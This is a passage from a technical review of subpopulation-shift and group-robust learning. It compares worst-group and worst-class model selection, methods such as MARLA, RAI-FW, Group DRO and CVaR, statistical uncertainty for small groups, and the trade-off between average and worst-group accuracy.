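| Highest balanced accuracy | 3.4 | 4.4 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Highest average accuracy | 10.2 | 18.6 | 30.9 | 7.2 |
| Lowest calibration error | 17.9 | 20.5 | 20.3 | 11.0 |

Worst-class accuracy was the best of 14 rules on 10 of the 12 datasets. The average loss of 2.4 points overstates the effect of lacking group labels, because a developer with a group-labelled validation set wouldn't always choose the stopping point that does best on the test set either. In a separate comparison averaged over methods, using worst-class accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy at validation led to a loss of less than 2 points.

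CelebA shows why the rule can work. Blond men make up 0.85% of the training images but 5.7% of the blond people. In data with these proportions, misclassifying every blond man lowers accuracy on the blond class almost seven times as much as it lowers average accuracy. But the rule can still miss the problem, because an accuracy of 94.3% on blond people could mean that the model gets every blond woman right and every blond man wrong.

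If each group falls within a single class, a class's accuracy is a weighted average of its groups' accuracies, so worst-class accuracy can't be lower than worst-group accuracy. Low worst-class accuracy is therefore enough reason to reject a model, but a model with high worst-class accuracy may still do poorly on some group.

The composition of the validation set matters too. In Waterbirds, the rare groups are more common in the validation set than in the training set, so they already count for more in the validation accuracy on each class. A developer who splits off part of the training data for validation doesn't have this advantage.

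### Results by type of shift

Yang and colleagues sorted the datasets into four types by their main problem. In spurious correlation, a model can rely on a shortcut, such as the background in Waterbirds. In attribute imbalance, some values of an attribute are rare, and in class imbalance, some labels are rare. In attribute generalization, some groups are missing from the training data.

To find out which part of the network needs correction, they balanced the data while training either the internal representation or the final classifier, and trained the other part in the ordinary way. The table gives the change in worst-group accuracy compared with ERM, in points:

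| Main type of shift | Balanced representation | Balanced classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Attribute imbalance | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Class imbalance | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Attribute generalization | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Balancing the classifier helped a lot with spurious correlations and class imbalance, where ERM had apparently learned usable features. It didn't help with attribute imbalance, and neither approach helped with missing groups. A method that does well on Waterbirds therefore may not fix a dataset in which, say, one ethnic group is simply rare.

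With no group labels at any stage, ERM had an average worst-group accuracy of 59.9% across the 12 datasets. Of two methods designed for unknown groups, JTT did about the same (60.1%) and CVaR did worse (57.8%). Methods that balanced the classes did better. Group DRO with classes as the groups reached 64.5%, and DFR, which here refitted the last layer with balanced classes, reached 66.2%. Almost half of DFR's advantage over ERM comes from CheXpert, a dataset of chest X-rays, where DFR's worst-group accuracy was 75.8% and ERM's was 41.7%. Some of the improvement without group labels therefore came from handling rare classes better, which requires only class labels.

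### No, partial and complete knowledge

Gourabathina and colleagues test a newer method, MARLA (Misclassification Aware Rank-Limited Adaptation), with three levels of group knowledge at validation. MARLA never uses group labels in training, so any difference between the three settings comes from model selection. It works in four steps:

1. Train an ordinary model on 80% of the training data.
2. Give each example in the other 20% a weight proportional to $\exp(\gamma(1-p_i))$, where $p_i$ is the probability that the model assigns to the correct label.
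3. Find the $k$ directions in the model's internal representation along which these weighted examples vary most.
4. Add a correction to the model's class scores that can use only these directions, and fit it by minimizing the weighted loss.

If $z(x)$ is the representation of an input, $f(x)$ its original class scores and $V_k$ the matrix of chosen directions, the new scores are

$$f(x)+A^\top V_k^\top z(x).$$

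The last step trains only the matrix $A$, which has $k$ numbers per class. With γ = 2, an example whose correct label has a probability of 10% counts about five times as much as one with 90%, and no example can count more than 7.4 times as much as another. This limits the influence of a mislabelled example but doesn't remove it.

Restricting the method to a few directions makes its results more stable. On CheXpert, worst-group accuracy was 75.3% with a standard deviation of 0.4 points over three runs. When Gourabathina and colleagues let the method change the whole last layer, it was 56.4% with a standard deviation of 9.1 points. Stable results probably also make selection easier, because a poor choice lowers accuracy less when the candidates are similar.

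The criterion for selecting models was worst-class accuracy when the groups were unknown and worst-group accuracy over all the groups when they were fully known. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent. GRACE is a registry of patients with acute coronary syndrome, and MIMIC-IV contains intensive-care records.

| Dataset | ERM, no knowledge | MARLA, no knowledge | MARLA, complete knowledge |
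|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 93.3 | 94.2 | 95.0 |
| MIMIC-IV | 72.1 | 78.2 | 79.0 |
| Waterbirds | 69.1 | 90.1 | 90.7 |
| CelebA | 57.6 | 82.8 | 85.0 |
| CivilComments | 63.2 | 71.6 | 72.9 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 69.7 | 69.6 |
| CheXpert | 41.7 | 75.3 | 75.2 |

Complete knowledge added only 0.8 points on average, with the largest gain on CelebA. Other methods depended much more on the labels. On GRACE, AFR rose from 52.7% with no knowledge to 87.6% with complete knowledge, and JTT rose from 67.2% to 90.2%. Both still scored below ERM, so a developer would have done better to keep the ordinary model on this dataset.

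MARLA had the highest worst-group accuracy on five of the seven datasets in the setting without group knowledge. On the five standard datasets, the results for ERM, JTT, CVaR and DFR match those in SubpopBench to the decimal, including the standard deviations, so they appear to come from its 2023 experiments. Differences in training procedure may therefore account for part of MARLA's lead over these older methods.

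Other recent methods had mixed results when selected by worst-class accuracy. Evidential Alignment averaged 68.0% over the seven datasets, EVaLS 53.4% and SELF 43.8%, compared with 66.2% for ERM and 80.3% for MARLA. Diverse Prototypical Ensembles came closest to MARLA, averaging about half a point less on the four datasets with published results.

In the setting with partial knowledge, the validation data recorded one attribute, such as race, and the test covered finer groups, such as combinations of race and gender. For CivilComments, one identity was known at a time, and the test covered all of them. MARLA did best in six of nine such tests. On CheXpert, however, selecting by the known groups gave 73.4% when race was known and 73.3% when gender was known, while selecting by worst-class accuracy gave 75.3%. The difference is about as large as the standard deviation between runs, so these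 results don't clearly favor either method.

### How accurately a test measures one group

After choosing a model, the developer has to measure its worst-group accuracy on new data. The best validation result is too optimistic, because selection favours models that scored well by chance on the validation examples. Suppose 16 models all have a true accuracy of 80% on a group with 50 validation examples. If they make their mistakes independently, the best of them will score about 89% on average. Real candidates tend to make many of the same mistakes, which reduces the effect.

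Even on new data, a small group gives an imprecise result. For a measured accuracy $\hat a$ on $n$ independent examples, the approximate 95% interval is

$$\hat a\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat a(1-\hat a)}{n}} .$$

With 80% accuracy on 50 examples, the interval extends 11 points either way, from 69% to 91%. Narrowing it to 5 points either way takes about 246 examples, and 2 points takes about 1,540. The formula is unreliable when a model makes very few mistakes. After 50 correct answers out of 50, it gives an interval of zero width, although a model with a true accuracy of 94% has a 5% chance of a perfect score. An exact binomial interval avoids this problem.

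Papers often report the standard deviation over several training runs. This shows how much the result depends on the random seed, but it doesn't capture the uncertainty from a small test set, because all the runs share the same test examples. The smallest CheXpert group in SubpopBench makes up 0.3% of the training data. If its share of the test set is similar, it has about 100 test images, and an accuracy of 75% on it would have an interval of about 8 points either way. The standard deviation over seeds for DFR on this dataset was 0.3 points.

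When two models are tested on the same examples, only the examples that exactly one of them gets right help show which is better. Suppose one model gets 40 of 50 cases right and another gets 43. If exactly one model is right in seven cases, and it is the second model in five of these, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance 45% of the time between equally good models, so the 6-point lead is weak evidence that the second model is better.

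Worst-group accuracy can also improve because a model predicts the rare class more often. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients are ill. One model detects 30 of them and raises 20 false alarms, and another detects 45 and raises 105. Worst-class accuracy rises from 60% to 89%, but precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, falls from 60% to 30%. In the models that Yang and colleagues trained, higher worst-group accuracy also went with lower worst-class precision and a larger calibration error. Whether a medical test is usable may depend on its precision.

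### The worst of many groups

Measuring many groups adds another problem, because the lowest result is likely to be an unlucky one. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 80% on every group and each group has 50 independent test examples. The expected value of the lowest measured accuracy falls as the number of groups rises:

| Number of groups | Expected lowest measured accuracy |
|---|---|
| 4 | 74% |
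| 16 | 70% |
| 64 | 66% |
| 144 | 64% |

The model is equally good in every row, so worst-group accuracies from tests with different numbers of groups are not directly comparable, even when the groups are the same size.

*Stylized Meta-Album* (Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem with photographs redrawn in different styles, such as Chinese painting or rayonism. Combining $K$ classes with $K$ styles gives $K^2$ groups. For independent groups with the same mean accuracy $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the paper gives the expected minimum accuracy as $\mu-\sigma\sqrt{2\log K^2}$. If the accuracies are normally distributed, this formula overstates the drop below the mean. With 64 groups it gives 2.9 standard deviations, but the correct value is about 2.3. The expected minimum still falls as groups are added.

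The noise also affects selection. If a few examples determine the lowest result, the model with the best worst-group accuracy may simply be the luckiest. Mussard and colleagues propose selecting by the average accuracy on the three worst groups. This average depends less on any single group, but it is also biased downward, with an expected value of 68% in the example with 64 equally good groups.

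Tests of the idea used subsampling to equal group sizes, on six datasets with ten choices of classes and styles and five seeds each. With 64 groups, selecting by the three worst groups gave better worst-group test accuracy than selecting by the single worst group on five of the six datasets, and averaged 47.3% against 43.3% over all six. Selecting by average accuracy gave 43.8%, but the validation groups were equally large, so this average weighted every group equally. With 16 groups, selecting by the three worst groups was better on only three datasets, and several differences were within the margin of error. The method seems most useful when there are dozens of groups, and it needs group labels for all of them.

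If the developer uses the final test data to identify the worst group, that group's 95% confidence interval from the same data is too narrow. Among 64 such intervals, about three will miss the true accuracy by chance. A simple correction is to divide the permitted 5% chance of a miss by the number of groups. For 64 groups of 50 examples, this widens the interval around an accuracy of 80% from ±11 to about ±19 percentage points. A developer who can collect more data can instead draw a new sample from the group that looked worst and measure the model's accuracy on that.

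### What to report

A report on a finished model should state:

- **The groups tested**, including how the attributes were combined and which examples belong to no group. Four groups and sixteen groups on CelebA give different worst-group accuracies for the same model.
- **The group knowledge used at each stage**, including the choice of settings and of the stopping epoch.
- **The size of each group** in the training, validation and test sets.
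- **An interval for each group's accuracy**, with the variation between training runs given separately.
- **Average accuracy beside worst-group accuracy**, both measured on the same version of the model.

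## What each setting costs in average accuracy

There is a trade-off between average error and worst-group error only if no single model has both the lowest average loss and the lowest worst-group loss. Whether such a model exists depends on how flexible the models are, how much data there is, and whether the same features go with different labels in different groups.

### When a trade-off must exist

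The earlier example with three groups and a single number θ shows the effect of limited capacity. ERM gives θ = 0.4, with an average loss of 0.34 and a worst-group loss of 2.56. Group DRO gives θ = 1, which lowers the worst-group loss to 1.00 but raises the average loss to 0.70. If the model had a separate number for each group, both methods would reach zero loss on all three.

*When do Minimax-fair Learning and Empirical Risk Minimization Coincide?* (Singh, Kleindessner and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version of this under two conditions. First, an example's features must be enough to determine its group. Second, whenever two models are available, the model that uses one of them for a given group and the other for everyone else must also be available. Decision trees of unlimited depth meet the second condition, and large neural networks roughly do, but linear models usually don't.

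Suppose that ERM picks model $f$, but another model $g$ has a lower loss on group B. A third model that used $g$ for group B and $f$ for the other groups would have a lower average loss than $f$, which contradicts the choice of $f$. ERM therefore does as well on every group as the best model for that group alone, so no other model can have a lower worst-group loss.

When groups share the same features but differ in their labels, extra capacity can't remove the trade-off between average and worst-group accuracy. Suppose that the features are identical for everyone and that group A makes up 90% of the data and group B the rest. The correct label is positive for 90% of group A and 20% of group B. A model that always predicts "positive" errs on 10% of A and 80% of B, or 17% on average. If the model doesn't know the group, its lowest possible worst-group error is 50%, which it reaches by guessing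 at random, and its average error is then also 50%. If the features included the group, the model could predict "positive" for A and "negative" for B, and it would err on 10% of A and 20% of B, or 11% on average.

Singh and colleagues prove that this problem can't arise if ERM finds the best prediction for every input and the group gives no further information about the label once the features are known. The second condition fails when groups depend on the label, as they do on CelebA, Waterbirds and CIFAR. Suppose 100 photographs look alike, but 70 show one class and 30 another. The most accurate model assigns them all to the larger class and misclassifies the 30 images of the smaller one. Assigning half of the photographs to the smaller class at random would correct 15 mistakes and create 35. Singh and colleagues point out that in the experiments of *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (2020), training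 for the worst group made little difference except where the groups were built from labels.

Both theorems cover only training loss, not the error that comes from a small sample. A network that has memorized its training set therefore shows no trade-off in training, even if it does badly on new cases. Training a separate model for each group isn't a general solution either. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) notes that separate models remove trade-offs between groups, while a single model lets a small group benefit from the data of larger, related groups. A separate model for waterbirds on land would have only 56 training images.

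To test the theory, Singh and colleagues compared ERM with an algorithm from *Minimax Group Fairness* (2020), which repeatedly runs ERM on reweighted groups. They used five types of model on 36 combinations of tabular dataset and group definition, with the group included as a feature. For each type of model, the results on test data supported the claim that ERM's worst-group accuracy was, on average, no more than 1 percentage point below the minimax algorithm's. The results didn't show that the two methods were equivalent.

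The minimax algorithm sometimes did much worse than ERM, even in training. An exact minimax solution can't have a higher worst-group training loss than ERM, so the optimizer probably failed, especially for neural networks. This makes ERM look better than it would against a minimax model that had been optimized well. The datasets also aren't independent, since 24 of the 36 combinations come from the same US census survey. The study is still a good reason to try ERM with a flexible model first when the data are tabular and the groups don't depend on the label.

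Training for the worst group can also lower average accuracy more than necessary. Suppose that group A makes up 10% of the data, group B makes up the rest, and no model can get below 20% error on group A. One model errs on 5% of group B and another on 15%. Both have a worst-group error of 20%, so they are equally good by Group DRO's objective, but their average errors are 6.5% and 15.5%. *Minimax Pareto Fairness* rules out the second model by requiring that no other model be better for one group without being worse for another. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* minimizes the worst group's error, then the second worst group's, and so on.

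### The RAI-FW training loop

Gupta and colleagues compare the three settings most directly, because they run the same algorithms with different constraint sets. One of these algorithms, RAI-FW, builds an ensemble with the Frank–Wolfe method, which repeatedly finds the most useful addition to the current solution and moves part of the way towards it.

Let $Q$ give the probability of using each model $h$ in the ensemble. The algorithm looks for the $Q$ that minimizes

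$$L_\eta(Q)=\max_{w\in W}\left\{\sum_i w_i\,\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}[\ell(h;z_i)]-\eta\sum_i w_i\log w_i\right\}.$$

The first sum is the ensemble's weighted loss. The second term rewards the adversary for spreading the weight, which stops the weights from changing abruptly between rounds. Training goes as follows:

1. Train one model briefly with ERM, to give every later model the same starting point.
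2. Calculate the current ensemble's average loss on each training example.
3. Find the weights in $W$ that maximize the expression in braces.
4. Starting from the ERM model, train a new model $h_t$ to minimize the loss under these weights.
5. Choose a step size $\gamma_t$ near $1/t$ by comparing the resulting worst weighted losses. Multiply the probabilities of the existing models by $1-\gamma_t$ and give the new model the probability $\gamma_t$.
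6. Double η if the worst weighted loss on the validation data has risen, then return to step 2.

What the developer knows about the groups affects $W$, which determines the weights in step 3 and the worst weighted losses in steps 5 and 6.

In a hypothetical example with two known groups, A makes up 90% of the data and B makes up 10%. The first model errs on 10% of A and 40% of B. If we ignore the second term, the adversary puts all the weight on B. A new model trained with these weights errs on 30% of A and 10% of B. With a step size of $\gamma$, the ensemble's errors are $10\%+20\%\,\gamma$ on A and $40\%-30\%\,\gamma$ on B. Both equal 22% at $\gamma=0.6$. This step size lowers the worst-group error from 40% to 22% but raises the average error from 13% to 22%. The search for the step size doesn't account for this increase in average error.

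Gupta and colleagues prove that after $T$ rounds, for a suitable η, the ensemble's worst weighted error exceeds the best possible value by an amount of order $\sqrt{\log(n)/T}$. They used at most five models. With five models and 45,000 training images, this expression is about 1.5. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the theorem guarantees little for ensembles this small.

### Unknown, partial and known groups compared

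The experiments used COMPAS, CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. They also used a version of CIFAR-10 that kept between 28.5% and 99.7% of the training images in each class. As before, the groups were the four combinations of race and sex on COMPAS and the classes on CIFAR.

In the partial setting, the algorithm again received only race on COMPAS and 20 bundles of classes on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, it received five pairs of classes. The ensembles consisted of linear classifiers on COMPAS and fairly small image networks on CIFAR. Each model trained for 500 steps on COMPAS and 2,000 on CIFAR. Gupta and colleagues ran every experiment with three random seeds.

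The table gives the average error and the worst-group error in percent. ERM is a single model of the same type.

| Dataset | ERM | RAI-FW, unknown groups | RAI-FW, partly known | RAI-FW, known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 27.1 / 66.0 | 27.5 / 63.8 | 27.9 / 58.9 | 27.9 / 52.9 |
| CIFAR-10, imbalanced | 14.2 / 33.6 | 13.9 / 32.6 | 13.5 / 29.4 | 13.0 / 26.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 11.4 / 27.0 | 10.9 / 23.4 | 11.2 / 24.0 | 11.4 / 20.3 |
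| COMPAS | 32.1 / 34.6 | 31.6 / 32.5 | 31.8 / 32.3 | 32.1 / 32.3 |

On CIFAR-100, full knowledge of the groups lowered the worst-class error by 10.9 points compared with no knowledge, but raised the average error by 0.4 points. On imbalanced CIFAR-10, each increase in knowledge lowered both the worst-class and the average error. On the original CIFAR-10, the algorithm did slightly worse on the worst class with partial knowledge than with none. On COMPAS, the three settings gave almost the same results.

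The average error probably fell on imbalanced CIFAR-10 because all ten classes are equally common in the standard test set. Giving more weight to the rare classes brings training closer to that balance. If the test set had the same class proportions as the training set, gains on the rare classes would count for less, and the average error might have risen.

Full knowledge also helps with methods other than RAI-FW. Gupta and colleagues tested RAI-GA, a generalization of AdaBoost, and single models trained with χ²-DRO or Group DRO. Full knowledge gave a lower worst-class error than no knowledge for all three approaches on all three versions of CIFAR. Partial knowledge did so in only six of the nine cases. On CIFAR-100, it lowered the worst-class error by 4.9 points with RAI-FW but by only 2.5 with RAI-GA and 1.9 with single models.

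The results for partial knowledge are also harder to interpret because the experiments used the intersection of the Group DRO set and a χ² ball. In its published form, this intersection can't protect a hidden group any better than Group DRO on the known groups, so the results are weak evidence of what a better constraint set could do with the same information.

On the artificial dataset with five known clusters and two hidden classes, ERM made no mistakes on one cluster. When RAI-FW used Group DRO on the clusters, that cluster became the worst, with an error of 10.0%, and the average error rose from 5.5% to 6.9%.

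Most of this loss in average accuracy was avoidable. RAI-GA had almost the same worst-cluster error but an average error of only 5.4%, and it matched ERM on the worse hidden class. With the intersection, the two algorithms had average errors of 5.1% and 5.2%, both below ERM's. The test set had 1,000 examples, so an average error 1.5 percentage points higher is about 15 more mistakes.

### Why the costs were small

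In the CIFAR experiments, the groups are the classes, so a developer could focus more on the classes with high error without collecting group labels. The experiments don't show how much average accuracy a developer would lose by protecting a group that spans several classes, such as photographs taken at night.

Comparing an ensemble with ERM also changes both the training objective and the number of models, since the ensemble contains up to five. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that a fair comparison is difficult. With known groups on CIFAR-100, a single model trained with Group DRO had an average error of 27.3% and a worst-class error of 57.0%. RAI-FW's worst-class error was 4.1 points lower and its average error 0.6 points higher. RAI-GA, which also builds an ensemble, had almost the same errors as the single model.

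On COMPAS, model capacity mattered more than knowing the groups. A network with three hidden layers, trained with ERM, had an average error of 31.3% and a worst-group error of 31.7%. Both are lower than RAI-FW achieved with linear models, even when it was given all the groups. This fits the theory of Singh and colleagues, since race and sex don't depend on the label. On CIFAR-100, a larger network lowered ERM's average error from 27.1% to 25.2%, but its worst-class error was still 64.0%, down from 66.0%.

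The worst-class errors are also imprecise. Each CIFAR-100 class has 100 test images, so the 95% interval around an error of 63.8% extends about 9 points either way. On CIFAR-10, with 1,000 test images per class, it extends almost 3 points, so the difference between 23.4% and 24.0% is well within sampling error. Gupta and colleagues write that they didn't tune the settings extensively, and better tuning could change small differences in either direction.

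The choice of settings can also hide a loss in average accuracy. Gupta and colleagues used α = 0.7 in their CVaR experiments on artificial data because lower values substantially worsened average performance. On one dataset, RAI-FW with this value lowered the worst-class error from 82.6% to 24.2% and the average error from 27.3% to 23.9%. But α = 0.7 guarantees protection only for groups that make up at least 70% of the data, and the smaller class made up 30%. A developer who wanted a guarantee for that class would need a lower α and have to accept more of the loss in average performance that the experiments avoided.

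### Cases with a large cost

CVaR was far more expensive on CelebA, where it raised the average error from 5.0% to 17.2% in the experiments of Zhai and colleagues. Part of the reason is the size of the groups. If accuracy rises by $g$ points on a group with share $q$ and falls by $c$ points on everyone else, average accuracy changes by

$$q\,g-(1-q)\,c .$$

Blond men make up only 0.85% of the images, so losing one point of accuracy on everyone else lowers average accuracy by more than the largest possible gain on blond men could raise it. CVaR can't concentrate on blond men, so it also changes the model's predictions on many other images.

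Knowing the groups can reduce the loss of average accuracy. *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling* (Seo and Han, 2024) compares several methods for training image networks on CelebA. ERM had an average accuracy of 95.5% and a worst-group accuracy of 34.5%. JTT, which infers the neglected groups, raised worst-group accuracy to 75.1% but lowered average accuracy by 5.7 points. Group DRO, which uses known groups, raised worst-group accuracy to 88.4% and lowered average accuracy by only 2.3 points.

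However, group labels don't help the average if the method discards much of the training data. Seo and Han compared two ways of balancing the known groups on Waterbirds. Reweighting examples gave a worst-group accuracy of 86.1% and an average accuracy of 95.1%, while discarding examples gave 86.5% and 87.3%. ERM's average was 97.2%. They attribute the lower average from discarding to the loss of 95% of the training images. All these averages weight each group by its share of the training set, because the test set has different proportions.

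### Comparing whole trade-off curves

Each of these results is one point on a curve. A developer can often obtain other points from the same trained model by changing how readily it predicts each class. Seo and Han multiply the model's score for each class by a constant and predict the class with the highest product. If a model gives a photograph a probability $p$ of showing blond hair and the constant for "blond" is $s$, it predicts "blond" when

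$$s\,p>1-p,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{1}{1+s}.$$

Raising $s$ from 1 to 4 lowers the threshold from the usual 50% to 20%, so the model labels more people as blond. It correctly recognises more blond men but also mislabels more people with dark hair. Trying many values of $s$ on a group-labelled validation set traces the curve in a few seconds, without any training. With more than two classes, Seo and Han choose the constants one class at a time.

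All numbers in the table are percentages on CelebA. Learning from Failure (LfF) trains a deliberately biased model alongside the main one and gives more weight to examples that are harder for the biased model. The fifth column shows worst-group accuracy after choosing $s$ to maximize it on the validation set.

| Method | Group labels in training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Worst-group accuracy after scaling | Coverage |
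|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 95.5 | 34.5 | 82.8 | 83.0 |
| Class reweighting | No | 94.2 | 70.6 | 82.7 | 82.9 |
| LfF | No | 92.4 | 55.6 | 78.7 | 74.1 |
| JTT | No | 89.8 | 75.1 | 82.9 | 77.3 |
| Group subsampling | Yes | 91.9 | 87.8 | 88.3 | 83.6 |
| Group reweighting | Yes | 92.9 | 88.6 | 90.0 | 86.9 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 93.2 | 88.4 | 89.7 | 87.3 |

Changing the threshold raised ERM's worst-group accuracy by 48 points, making it nearly the same as JTT's after scaling. JTT's original 41-point lead over ERM therefore came mainly from the two models being at different points on their curves. The methods that used group labels in training kept a lead of 5 to 7 points, so they improved the curve itself.

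The paper also reports an average accuracy of 95.8% for ERM after scaling. But Seo and Han choose the constants separately for each measure, so no single version of the ERM model has both 95.8% average accuracy and 82.8% worst-group accuracy. A developer has to compare the two accuracies at the same value of $s$.

Coverage, in the last column, summarizes the whole curve. For each minimum average accuracy $c$, it takes the best worst-group accuracy that the model can reach while meeting this minimum, then averages over $c$:

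$$\text{coverage}=\int_0^1\max_s\big\{\text{worst-group accuracy}(s):\ \text{average accuracy}(s)\ge c\big\}\,dc .$$

Suppose a model can reach only two points, one with 95% average accuracy and 40% worst-group accuracy, and another with 90% and 80%. The best worst-group accuracy is 80% for every $c$ up to 90%, and 40% for $c$ between 90% and 95%. Coverage is therefore $0.90\times80\%+0.05\times40\%=74\%$.

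Coverage doesn't depend on one choice of threshold, but most of it comes from values of $c$ that nobody would accept in practice. Models with different trade-offs can also have the same coverage. A model fixed at 90% average and 80% worst-group accuracy has a coverage of 72%, and so does one fixed at 96% and 75%. A developer who needs an average accuracy of at least 94% would learn more by comparing the methods' worst-group accuracies at that level.

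Scaling works well on CelebA because the worst group belongs to the rarer class, and the other groups can lose some accuracy without becoming the worst. It helps less on Waterbirds, where lowering the threshold for "waterbird" helps waterbirds on land but hurts landbirds on water. Scaling raised ERM's worst-group accuracy there only from 76.3% to 81.6%, while Group DRO reached 88.0% without scaling. On the satellite images, where the groups are regions of the world and don't depend on the label, scaling added just 1.2 points to ERM's worst-group accuracy of 34.5%. Group DRO did no better than ERM there, with 33.7%.

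Seo and Han also sort the validation images into 20 clusters by the network's internal representation and choose separate constants for each cluster. Each test image gets the constants of the nearest cluster. This raised ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 89.3%, possibly because the clusters separate land from water backgrounds.

Both versions need group labels for validation, so a developer who has none can't use them. A 1% sample of the CelebA validation set has about 200 images, including about two of blond men. With that sample, ordinary scaling still gave ERM a worst-group accuracy of 79.2%, but the standard deviation over three runs was 10.3 points. The version with clusters, which has many more constants to choose, fell from 88.7% with the full validation set to 60.4% with the sample.

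A curve of average against worst-group accuracy also doesn't show every way a model gets worse. For example, lowering the threshold for "blond" produces more false positives, which reduces precision. Yang and colleagues observed the same conflict between worst-group accuracy and precision across their models.

### Moving along the curve during training

Scaling changes only the final decision, while the constraint set can also change what the model learns. CVaR with α = 1 and χ²-DRO with ρ = 0 are both ERM. Lowering α concentrates training on fewer examples. For small ρ, the gap between χ²-DRO's worst weighted loss and the average loss is proportional to $\sqrt\rho$, so values such as 0.02, 0.08, 0.18 and 0.32 increase the gap in roughly even steps, while evenly spaced values such as 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 don't. Each value of α or ρ requires a new training run.

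Another option is to mix the worst weighted loss with the average loss:

$$(1-\lambda)\,R(\theta)+\lambda\,R_W(\theta)=\max_{w\in W}\sum_i\left(\frac{1-\lambda}{n}+\lambda w_i\right)\ell_i .$$

The right-hand side again describes a game against an adversary, but every example keeps at least a fraction $1-\lambda$ of its ordinary weight, so a common group can't lose all its influence as it can in Group DRO.

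In the example with three groups and a single number θ, mixing ERM with Group DRO gives the following results:

| λ | θ | Average loss | Worst-group loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.34 | 2.56 |
| 0.125 | 0.6 | 0.38 | 1.96 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 1.44 |
| 0.375 or more | 1.0 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

The first step lowers the worst-group loss by 0.60 and raises the average loss by 0.04. The last step lowers the worst-group loss by 0.44 and raises the average loss by 0.20. The average loss increases so little in the first step because it is flat near its minimum. When θ moves a small distance $d$ away from the ERM solution, the average loss rises by $d^2$, while the worst-group loss falls by about $3.2\,d$. The same applies to other models with a smooth training loss, so a small reduction in the worst-group loss usually raises the average training loss very little.

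Minimizing a weighted sum of the average and worst-group losses can miss points on the trade-off curve if the curve is not convex, because the solution may jump from one end to the other as the weight changes. A developer can avoid this by setting a limit on the worst-group loss and minimizing the average loss within it. *Minimax Group Fairness* includes an algorithm that relaxes the worst-group target in this way to improve overall accuracy.

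Which point to choose depends on how common the groups will be in use. The classifier from the beginning erred on 2% of group A and 40% of group B. Suppose that a more robust version errs on 6% of A and 12% of B. If B makes up 5% of the cases, the robust version raises the average error from 3.9% to 6.3%. The two versions have the same average error when

$$2\%+38\%\,q=6\%+6\%\,q,$$

which gives $q=12.5\%$. If B's share grows beyond that, the robust version is also the more accurate one on average.
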